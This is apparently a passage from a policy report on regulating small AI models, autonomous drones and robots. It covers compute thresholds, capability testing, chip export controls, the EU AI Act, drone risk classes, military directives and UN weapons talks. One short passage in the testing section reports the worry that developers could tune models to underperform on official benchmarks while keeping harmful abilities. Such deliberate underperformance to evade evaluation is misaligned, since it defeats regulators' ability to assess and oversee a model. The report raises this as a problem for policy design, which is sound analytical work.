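Even the existing thresholds will cover many more models within a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in investment, hardware and how compute is spread across models. It forecasts 235 notable models (state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important) above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, or 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

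*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. It forecasts 165 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, up from about 30 in April 2025.

Lower thresholds cover far more models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Fewer than half were notable, so forecasts based on notable models undercount more as the threshold falls. These forecasts are of little use at 10^18 FLOP. For scale, Puri found more than 5,000 open language models on a single public leaderboard, a count that excludes other kinds of AI.

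A regulator could limit the number of models covered by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a median of 14 to 16 models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, and that this number would stay stable in the coming years. But such a threshold rises as the largest run grows. When xAI trained Grok 4 with 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have been 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is five times the EU's figure and even further above the compute used to train any dedicated robot model.

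### Misuse on ordinary computers

Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, examined whether governments could adjust compute limits to stop people misusing small models. The study covers models with fewer than 30 billion parameters that generate text, images or speech. On one leaderboard of language models, the model size needed to average 35 per cent across six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Puri cautions that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, so practical ability may have improved less.

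Puri then estimated the compute needed for four harmful campaigns based on real cases:

- fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees of one company
- about 65,000 social media posts about Brexit
- telephone fraud using a cloned voice
- about 100,000 fake nude images

For each campaign, Puri measured how much computation an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, used to generate each text, image or piece of speech. Simulations then varied details such as model size and message length. Puri extended the ranges by a factor of ten in both directions to allow for missing steps and more efficient software. One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle much of each range, and US export controls covered neither chip. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri says they would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

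For comparison, Puri estimated the compute for five ordinary uses of AI. Four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car took 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP, and predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10^17 to 10^18. Puri concludes that all five uses need more compute than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt a lot of legitimate business and research.

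The published figures don't support that conclusion for all five. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so even the smallest email campaign Puri simulated would take about 10^15 FLOP, at least ten times Puri's figure for a day of call-centre transcription. But the argument only requires harmful and ordinary uses to overlap in compute, and they clearly do.

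Puri did not study robots or establish that models this small could carry out the campaigns successfully, and the campaign estimates cover the compute needed to run models rather than train them. But the overlap problem is probably even worse for drones, because software needs much the same computation to recognise a truck whether it is helping a car avoid the truck or guiding a weapon to hit it.

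Puri thinks compute limits would help against drone swarms, where more compute allows more harm. This is doubtful if the drones run their models onboard, because each drone carries its own cheap processor and a bigger swarm doesn't need a data centre.

### Is compute still a useful proxy?

Some critics reject compute thresholds even for language models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. She argues that governments could not have justified the choice scientifically, because researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but its performance on particular tasks is often much more erratic.

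Larger models are not always better. Hooker notes that Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. Better data and training methods can make up for a large difference in size.

Several of her other objections apply particularly well to robots. Regulators count compute for one model at a time, but many products combine several models, and a robot's planner, movement model and balance controller could each be below the threshold. Different kinds of AI also need very different amounts of compute, so no single threshold works for all of them. Compute also doesn't measure safety, since a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may have used as much compute as one that has not.

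Epoch AI, writing with Google DeepMind policy staff in 2025, explains why compute has become a worse proxy for capability. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Since then, developers have found ways to improve models that need less compute. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which likely added less than 10 per cent to the training compute. Given more time to reason, o1 scored 77 per cent on a benchmark of difficult science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o.

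The official counts also omit some compute, such as that used to train reward models, which grade another model's answers during its training. Giving a finished model tools such as web search can improve it without further training. Epoch AI still considers compute useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, partly because the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear in the largest training runs.

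Pilz and colleagues explain that as training becomes more efficient, the companies that spend the most reach a new capability first, and smaller developers reach it later. A government that watches the largest models can therefore learn about a danger and prepare defences before the capability spreads. But drone autonomy did not spread from the largest models to smaller ones, so inspecting frontier language models would have given little warning of MonoRace or of the drone in Zaporizhzhia. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous capabilities may first appear in specialised models that need little compute.

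The case for keeping compute thresholds is that the alternatives have worse problems. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that the number of users and the amount of money spent are even worse guides to a model's performance than compute. User numbers are also unknown until after a model's release, which may be too late. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups, and most of the tests would be wasted on harmless models. Like Heim and Koessler, Transformer would use compute only to choose which models to test, and would base restrictions on the results.

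This argument works well for frontier language models. Transformer's main concern is capabilities that no model has yet but the next generation might have, and it accepts that compute thresholds are poorly suited to many existing harms. Drones that recognise their own targets already exist, so the argument does little to support using compute thresholds for them. But regulators testing small models would still need some way to choose which ones to test, even if it weren't compute.

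Hooker proposes a filter that could cover narrow models. Each year, regulators would examine roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked by an index of several measures related to risk. They could group models by type, so that they compare a drone's image detector with other specialised models rather than with GPT-6 Astra. They would need a register of specialised models, which doesn't exist. They would also examine the same share of a group however many of its models were dangerous, so they could end up examining harmless models or missing dangerous ones.

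### The special threshold for biology

The United States briefly had a separate compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA and proteins. Executive Order 14110 set it at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, developers of models above it had to report to the federal government on how they managed risks.

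Biological models can be very capable with little compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio told the US government that biological design tools pose a separate risk from general-purpose models. It warned that these tools could raise the "ceiling" of harm by helping skilled people develop biological weapons worse than natural pathogens.

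By July 2024, Heim and Koessler had identified only one model that probably exceeded the biological threshold. Hooker identifies the protein model xTrimoPGLM as exceeding it by about six times, and says many others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. She did not think these models posed a decidedly different risk from earlier ones, so the threshold did not seem to mark any real increase in danger. AlphaFold, the standard example of a powerful low-compute model, used a thousandth of the threshold amount of compute.

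The threshold also applied unevenly to different kinds of protein model. According to Epoch AI, the top models that generate protein sequences use about ten times as much compute as specialised models, such as AlphaFold, that predict a protein's properties. A single threshold is therefore more likely to cover the sequence generators, whether or not they are more dangerous.

The word "primarily" in the order created a loophole. A developer could keep biological sequences below half of the training data and face only the general threshold of 10^26. Hooker gives two examples of models that could work with biological sequences but probably would not have counted as biological. One is Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters.

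No compute threshold seems to have replaced this one since President Trump revoked the order, and the EU can designate only general-purpose models. The safety of most biological models therefore depends on their developers' own precautions, and few developers report any. In a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024, Epoch AI found that only 2.3 per cent had documented tests for dangerous capabilities before release. About 95 per cent of the frontier language models had safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models.

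These percentages don't measure how many of the models are dangerous. Many may need no safeguards, and AI tools extracted most of the information without a full manual check. Epoch AI also doubts that compute is the main constraint on biological AI, where progress seems to depend more on the quantity and quality of data. It suspects that compute matters even less for misuse.

A legislature could write a similar threshold for drones, perhaps for models trained mainly on aerial images. This threshold would apply to models that aren't general-purpose, but developers could escape it by adding other images to the training data. It would also cover software for surveying crops or inspecting roofs.

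### Testing what a model can do

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that US policy relies on compute because the government never settled which harms it was trying to prevent. They propose defining the "weaponization" of AI by its effects. Under their definition, an AI system is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain a decisive advantage in a conflict, or to make either of these substantially easier. A system also qualifies if it is immediately capable of such effects, whatever its developer intended.

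This definition does not depend on compute. Gupta and Reddie base it on the law of armed conflict, which requires states to review the effects and foreseeable use of new weapons as well as their physical design.

Gupta and Reddie cite Ukraine's use of models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers, which are about one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. Gupta and Reddie also cite Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Because a data set can be the critical part of such a system, they want governments to test data and algorithms as well as hardware.

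Because of the word "immediately", a crop-monitoring model would not qualify if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets, but it would if a trivial modification were enough. This distinction is meant to protect ordinary research, but it is hard to draw for image detectors. Bosello and colleagues had to label only 80 pictures by hand to adapt their gate detector to a new hall. If a similar effort could turn a crop monitor into a vehicle detector, a regulator would have to decide whether the modification was trivial.

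Gupta and Reddie would measure capability with benchmarks that specify the data, scoring, operating conditions and hardware. For target recognition, testers might measure how many targets the software finds and how many of its detections are correct, including when its sensors are degraded or an enemy is jamming it. Gupta and Reddie criticise the existing Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark because it mainly tests a model's knowledge rather than what the model can do.

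Researchers would keep repeating the "live" benchmarks with the best available algorithms, data and hardware. If a dangerous capability became possible with cheaper equipment, the government would find out and could adjust its rules. Gupta and Reddie would therefore keep compute thresholds but base them on test results.

### Who would test, and when?

Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency, would design and oversee the tests. The National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives researchers access to computing, would provide a secure facility with no outside connection, where companies could submit models without exposing them to theft. The testers would be independent of the companies, and outside researchers and civil society groups would have a say in how the system was run.

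A secure data centre is a good place to test a language model, but a drone also needs to be tested on a flying range, because its danger depends on its camera, airframe and flight controller as well as its recognition software. Simulation and tests of a single model can't fully replace physical tests, as MonoRace's crashes and Claude's results with the robot dog showed.

Compute can be estimated before training, but a capability test needs a model to test. This delay matters less for small models. A frontier language model takes months to train, and someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company before the final tests. A small detector may take only hours to train, so waiting until afterwards to test it adds little risk. Testing before publication is more important, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

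Testing a narrow model may also be much cheaper than testing a language model, which can respond to countless different requests. Running the generic image detector on 10,000 test images, at 9 billion operations per image, takes 9 × 10^13 FLOP. The consumer graphics card that trained the simulated racing drone could do this in about two seconds at its peak rate. Most of the money would go on collecting realistic images, paying staff and flying real drones, and many models could be tested on the same images. Transformer's objection to testing every model is therefore weaker for image detectors, although the number of them would still be a problem.

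With a capability test, it is harder to tell developers in advance whether they have to take it. Gupta and Reddie would require anyone deploying or exporting "advanced capabilities" to show that these do not materially increase risk. A small company may not know whether its detector is advanced enough to need testing until it has tested it. Versions of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had a similar problem because they also covered models below a compute threshold if their capabilities were similar to those of models above it. Transformer supports this approach but calls it "a bit of a fudge".

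A clearer rule would list functions, such as recognising people or vehicles from the air and steering towards them. Developers would know before training whether they were building a model for one of these functions. A listed function would trigger testing, and the results would determine what else the developer had to do. Transformer recommends the same two-stage approach, but uses compute rather than function to decide which models to test.

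Developers could still evade the tests. Puri warns that some might tune a model to do badly on official benchmarks while keeping its harmful abilities. They could also submit a weak version and improve it later. Even updates made in good faith can change the result. For example, extra training on harmless tasks made π0.5 cause harm more often. A test result should therefore expire when the developer substantially retrains the model.

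Hostile armies and armed groups would not submit their models for testing. Live benchmarks could still be useful, because government testers could find out for themselves what a small team can build from public software and cheap parts. The results could help police and armed forces prepare.

### Why chip controls miss small computers

Chip controls are another way to regulate compute. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China's military modernisation by limiting its access to the hardware for advanced AI. The restrictions are based on the chips' processing power and how fast they exchange data with other chips. That speed matters when thousands of chips train one large model together, but a drone usually needs only one small computer.

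To process 30 pictures a second, the generic detector would need about 270 billion operations a second, or about half a per cent of the peak rate of the graphics card that trained the racing drone. At its peak rate, the same card could train the detector in about eight hours, so restricting data-centre chips would not prevent people from training or running it. To include this kind of hardware, the controls would have to cover gaming computers and many laptops.

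This is also a problem for Gupta and Reddie's proposal. They want the Commerce Department to update its thresholds immediately if a benchmark shows a dangerous application working on mid-range processors, so that the thresholds cover the hardware the application needs. That hardware might be a cluster of processors for automated hacking, which a government could perhaps control, but for onboard target recognition it would be cheap, widely sold devices like the one in the Zaporizhzhia strike.

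Gupta and Reddie also blame the lack of a clear definition of harm for sudden changes in US policy. In January 2025, the Commerce Department extended its controls to the weights of some large models, but within four months it announced that it would withdraw the rule, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025, the government allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A definition based on effects might have made these decisions harder to justify, but small computers would still be just as difficult to control.

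Governments can also restrict sales by destination, whatever a chip's performance, but such restrictions did not keep small Nvidia computers out of Russian weapons.

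## Can rules depend on where and for what a system is used?

A system's deployment context is where people use it, for what purpose and around whom. Many safety rules already depend on context, because the same software can be harmless in one place and lethal in another. A robot arm that swings too far hits nothing in a fenced test hall but could kill someone on a busy street. These rules don't depend on training compute, so they can cover a model as small as MonoRace's control network.

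The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore does not cover a company's tests of a robot in its own laboratory, but it can apply once the company tests the robot among the public.

### High-risk uses in the AI Act

Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and ensure that the systems are accurate and robust.

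A system can be classed as high-risk because it is used for something on a list of sensitive uses. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control. Most of the listed uses involve decisions about people, such as whom to hire, so few robots or drones would qualify. A police drone that recognises faces probably would, but a farmer's drone that uses the same camera and flight software to count sheep would not.

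A system can also be high-risk because of product safety law. The European Parliament explains that this applies to AI used as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy. The Act as adopted in 2024 limits this to products that need an independent assessment before sale, which excludes many ordinary products.

Neither set of rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and those for products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

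The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. The regulation's preamble adds that a system has no safety function if it serves only purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency.

Suppose a warehouse robot has one model that stops the arm when a person comes near and another that decides how to grip boxes. The first is clearly a safety component. If a bad grip could throw a heavy box at a worker, the second would seem to qualify too because its failure is dangerous, even if the manufacturer describes it as mere automation. This limits how far a company can avoid the rules by describing its product carefully.

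### Robots as machinery

Most robots count as machinery in EU law, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Act overlapped with the Machinery Regulation, and legislators wanted manufacturers to follow one set of rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These will cover AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine, so the new definition still matters for robots.

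The added requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace accidents, says that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

The Machinery Regulation takes effect sooner. APA Engineering, an engineering services company, tells manufacturers to prepare for a January 2027 deadline. For about a year and a half after that, new robots may have to meet the general machinery rules but not the added AI requirements. The Machinery Regulation partly fills this gap by requiring independent assessment of some safety components that use machine learning.

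*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) says the regulation covers matters such as a machine's materials, its emergency stop and the risk of trapping somebody inside. The regulation also forbids a machine with some autonomy from acting beyond "its defined task and movement space". This rule suits a robot arm behind a fence, which has one job and a fixed reach. It is harder to apply to a household robot, because people buy one so that it can do whatever they ask.

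### One drone over a field and over a city

Drones come mainly under aviation law. The European Union's amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but leave aviation authorities in charge of approvals.

Low-risk drone flights in the EU need no individual permission. For riskier ones, the operator usually has to assess the danger and apply to the national aviation authority for permission. The standard assessment method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, a group of national aviation regulators. Version 2.5, published in 2024, gives each flight a ground risk class based on the drone's size, top speed and the number of people below.

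The table shows the classes for a delivery drone that is two metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second.

| Ground below | People per square kilometre | Ground risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced site | Only people involved in the flight | 1 |
| Farmland | Fewer than 5 | 3 |
| Villages and small towns | 50 to 500 | 5 |
| City | 500 to 5,000 | 6 |
| Dense city centre | 5,000 to 50,000 | 7 |

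The drone and its software are the same in every row. Each tenfold increase in population density adds one to the class, because a falling drone is then about ten times as likely to hit someone. The operator has to base the class on the density of the most crowded part of the area, including a margin around the route in case the drone strays.

SORA then combines the ground risk with the risk of hitting another aircraft to assign a level from I to VI, which determines how much proof of safety the operator needs. At low altitude in uncontrolled airspace, the flight over farmland would typically be at level II, where the authority accepts much of the operator's own evidence. The flight over the city would be at level V, where the EU's aviation safety agency generally has to certify the drone's design.

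Operators can reduce the risk class by making a crash less harmful. A very reliable parachute could lower the city flight from class 6 to class 4, and its level from V to IV. The rule therefore rewards a real safety improvement, which a compute threshold does not do.

SORA covers only accidents. It does not assess armed drones, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for permission. Even for lawful flights, Perlo and colleagues write, national authorities often rely on pilots' own declarations that a flight poses little danger, for example because it will not pass over groups of bystanders.

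### Gaps in American, European and British rules

Perlo and colleagues examined whether existing civilian rules are ready for robots that act on their own. They divide the risks of embodied AI into four types:

- physical risks, which include both accidents and deliberate attacks
- informational risks, such as a household robot recording its owners or giving them false information
- economic risks, such as lost jobs and greater inequality
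- social risks, such as discrimination, unclear liability and unhealthy attachment to a robot

They then looked at how American, EU and British policies treat these risks in three related technologies: conventional robots, self-driving vehicles and software-only AI agents. They found that the policies at least partly covered physical risks but seriously lacked rules on economic risks for all three technologies. Rules based on deployment context do little about economic risks, because a warehouse robot can be safe and lawful in every building where it works and still put people out of a job.

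The rules for self-driving vehicles are the most developed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a vehicle drives itself. German law makes the vehicle's "keeper", roughly its owner, strictly liable for injuries if the vehicle needs almost no human input. A proposed American programme would require approved manufacturers to share details of how they trained their vehicles, where the vehicles are meant to drive and who oversees them.

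The rules for self-driving cars are hard to copy for other robots. Cars mostly stay on roads, and governments had regulated drivers and vehicles for decades before self-driving cars existed. There is no comparable licensing system to build on for robots that care for people at home, and it is not obvious which regulator should oversee them.

Drone rules also assume that a person is in control. The EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every flight, even if the drone navigates on its own. Britain requires drones to be able to land safely if they lose communication, and the United States requires them to broadcast their identity and position. But a June 2025 executive order made it easier for American companies to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

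Perlo and colleagues identify three main gaps in safety policy. Governments have no good way to certify robots that move freely between homes, shops and schools. There are few reliable tests of what such robots can do or how safe they are, and no law requires companies to use these tests. Rules for monitoring robots after sale are vague. The Machinery Regulation, for instance, requires that people be able to correct a machine "at all times", but this could mean stopping it mid-movement or sending it a software update later.

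They also call the EU's rules on storing data contradictory, because the Machinery Regulation requires storage for a year and the AI Act for at least six months. This problem seems minor, since a manufacturer that keeps the data for a year would satisfy both. The 2026 amendments should also combine the two requirements in one law. The lack of certification is more serious, and Perlo and colleagues recommend that governments require robots to pass safety evaluations before public use and that developers publish a description of how they trained them.

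### Military use

The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The 2026 amendments changed other parts of the same article but not this exclusion. A company that sells the same drone software to an army and to civilian rescue services has to follow the Act for the civilian product. If it sells only to the army, the Act does not apply, however dangerous the software is.

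Other law applies to weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. States review their own weapons and usually do not publish the results.

Like other tests, a review can go out of date if an army retrains the software. A review also cannot stop an army from misusing a lawful weapon. Ukrainian investigators say people sent the drone in Zaporizhzhia to a civilian petrol station, and deliberately attacking civilian objects is illegal with any weapon.

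The US Defense Department has more specific rules in Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them.

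The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it treats some uses more leniently than others. For example, a supervised system that defends a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack does not need the senior review if it targets objects rather than people. The same recognition software would generally need approval in a drone that hunts for targets on land. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when commanders would be most tempted to use a poorly tested weapon.

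### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have mostly discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to expert meetings between 2014 and 2016. The member states then set up a formal group of government experts, which has met every year since.

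The group has provisionally agreed on a description of the weapons it is discussing. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This description applies regardless of the training compute or the type of model. A drone that only follows a vehicle after a pilot has marked it probably would not fit the description, but the drone in Zaporizhzhia probably would if its software picked out the propane tank.

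If "can" means only that the weapon must be capable of choosing a target, the description includes a drone with an autonomous mode that its operator has switched off. That would make the trigger harder to evade than one based on how an army says it uses the drone.

In September 2026, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The next month, a Peruvian ambassador proposed that states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year for two years. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) saw broad political support for controls, noting that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on 29 October.

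The convention's review conference in November gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. States will decide whether the instrument should be binding only after drafting it. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so either country could block the proposal.

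Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference was gone.

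Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's view seems more accurate, because the expert group already had a mandate to work on elements of an instrument, and its new mandate leaves the main dispute open and lets either opponent block a binding text in 2028.

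Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, though JURIST says this includes states that are merely open to negotiating one. A treaty among these countries could be stricter, because opponents could not veto it, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

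### When context rules fail

Rules based on deployment context work best when regulators already know about a use and can describe it. Regulators can then require more proof of safety for a drone flight over a city without knowing how the drone's model works or how much compute its training took. Such rules can also exempt chess programs and spam filters, which a very low compute threshold would cover.

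One weakness of these rules is that they often take effect late, because somebody must first recognise a dangerous use, add it to the law and write standards for it. The AI Act's product rules will start four years after the Act came into force. Even then, under the European Union's amendments, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the requirements apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This could give companies an incentive to release products early and change them as little as possible.

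The rules also rely heavily on what a provider says its system is for. A company could market vehicle-following software for filming car races, even though it would work just as well for an attack. The part of the safety component definition that covers dangerous failures doesn't solve this, because the software could work perfectly during the attack.

In another area, EU legislators have adopted a rule that does not depend only on a system's declared purpose. The 2026 amendments ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the preamble, the ban covers systems intended for this use, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make such images where the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A similar rule could require sellers of tracking software to guard against foreseeable weapon use. It would be difficult to draft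 because tracking software is made to follow moving objects, whereas few image generators need to be able to undress people.

A buyer can also change a system's purpose. The AI Act partly addresses this. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a business that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider. This works if the business is known to the authorities and wants to obey the law. An armed group that converts a camera drone into a weapon would ignore these duties, and the Act does not apply to an army that does the same.

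Defenders of these rules can reply that regulators can also enforce them against the companies that supply a system. The law firm Cooley notes that the AI Act binds providers, importers and distributors as well as the organisations that use a system. A regulator can inspect a manufacturer's tests, stop an importer from bringing in unsafe robots and order a shop to withdraw them. These companies have addresses and assets, so they are easier to hold responsible than an anonymous drone pilot. They can also build in protections that a careless user would not think of, such as an emergency stop or a limit on where a drone can fly.

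Rules based on where and for what a system is used work well for preventing accidents. They work less well against deliberate attacks, because an attacker doesn't need to buy a finished product. An importer can check the safety documents of a complete drone but can't know what software a buyer will later install on a small computer.

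## Can rules depend on the physical power a system commands?

An actuator is a part that turns a command into physical action, such as a motor, a valve or a gripper. A system's actuator authority is how much its software can do through such parts without a person's confirmation. The term is a proposal, not an established legal category, but safety laws and standards already limit its five measurable parts:

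- energy, which the system can deliver in a collision or release in some other way
- force, or how hard it can push, grip or squeeze
- speed
- reach, or how far away it can act
- reversibility, meaning whether a person can step in and undo the action before it does harm

A machine can score high on one part of physical power and low on another. A factory press has enormous force but hardly any reach, while a small drone can fly for kilometres with little force. The energy that causes harm can also come from outside the machine. A modest motor can open a dam's gate and release enough water to flood a town.

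### Energy and speed in drone rules

A moving object's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass in kilograms and v is its speed in metres per second. Energy is therefore proportional to mass but rises with the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it. At 19 metres per second (68 km/h), a 250-gram drone has ½ × 0.25 × 19², or about 45 joules, and a 900-gram drone has about 162.

The European Union (2025) uses these masses and this speed to define its two lightest classes of drone, C0 and C1. The FAA (2025), the US federal aviation regulator, divides drone flights over people into four categories. The first three have physical limits, and drones in the fourth need an airworthiness certificate.

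| Rule | Physical limit | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| EU class C0 | Under 250 g, and at most 19 m/s | Up to 45 J carried |
| EU class C1 | At most 19 m/s, and either under 900 g or under 80 J to a person's head | Up to 162 J carried, or 80 J transferred |
| US Category 1 | 0.55 pounds (250 g) | No energy limit |
| US Category 2 | Injury less severe than from 11 foot-pounds | 15 J transferred |
| US Category 3 | Injury less severe than from 25 foot-pounds | 34 J transferred |

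The 80-joule limit and the American limits apply to the energy a drone transfers on impact, which is usually less than its total kinetic energy. A drone that strikes a glancing blow keeps some of its motion, and its plastic arms absorb energy as they bend or break. A 900-gram drone flying at 19 metres per second would meet the 80-joule limit if it transferred less than half its energy.

The American limits differ from the European one in kind as well as strictness. A drone must cause a less severe injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 or 25 foot-pounds would, so a soft or padded drone might qualify even if it transferred more energy. All three categories also ban exposed rotating parts that would cut skin, because even a very light drone's propellers can do so.

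The EU's 80-joule test assumes that the drone hits a head at terminal velocity, the greatest speed it reaches in a fall. The speed limit of 19 metres per second applies only to level flight, so it doesn't cap the speed of a fall. Ignoring air resistance, a failed drone reaches that speed after falling about 18 metres, and C1 drones may fly as high as 120 metres.

MonoRace, the Delft racing drone, weighed just under a kilogram and reached 28 metres per second, which gave it almost 400 joules of kinetic energy. It is too fast for either of the EU's two lightest drone classes. A rule based on energy or speed can therefore cover a machine whose control network is too small for any realistic compute threshold to catch.

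These limits are based on security risk as well as energy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) says that operators should register if their drone could transfer more than 80 joules to a person. It says they should also register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, because studies had found that drones of that size pose a security risk.

### Reach and payload in missile controls

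Missile export controls depend on both range and payload. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that began in 1987, member states are most reluctant to export rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They apply looser controls to systems with the same range but a smaller payload. The founders chose 500 kilograms because it was the approximate weight of a crude nuclear warhead.

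A manufacturer cannot avoid the stricter controls by advertising a lighter payload. A rocket or drone can often carry more over a shorter distance, so governments have to consider what it could do with a different balance of payload and fuel.

Thresholds designed for nuclear missiles miss most of the drones used in Ukraine. A Shahed can fly much farther than 300 kilometres, but its warhead weighs far less than 500 kilograms, so it falls in the less strictly controlled group. A short-range attack drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive is below both thresholds. A legislature could set lower thresholds, but these would start to cover drones that deliver parcels or spray crops.

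### Force and distance in robot standards

A robot arm can injure someone by squeezing them even if it moves slowly, so ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, limits force as well as speed. The standard was first written for robots behind fences, but the 2025 revision incorporated a separate specification for robots that work alongside people, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

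One method in the standard keeps the robot from touching anyone while it is moving dangerously. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops as that person approaches. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second, and the system takes half a second to react and stop. The gap could shrink by 1.3 metres in that time, so the system has to start reacting while the person is farther away than that.

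Another method allows contact but limits how hard it can be. The standard has separate limits for force and for pressure, which is force divided by the area of contact. A push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, might only be uncomfortable if a padded robot arm spreads it over 20 square centimetres. The same push through a tool tip of a tenth of a square centimetre exerts 200 times the pressure. The limits also depend on the body region and on whether the contact traps a body part, such as a hand, or knocks it aside.

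The 2025 revision also introduced lighter requirements for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. Manufacturers had previously faced the same requirements whatever a robot's size or payload. The requirements therefore already depend on physical power, regardless of whether a conventional program or a neural network moves the arm.

These limits do not apply to every machine. The part of the ISO (2025) standard that covers robot applications excludes military, law enforcement, underwater and airborne uses.

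### Can people rely on the limit?

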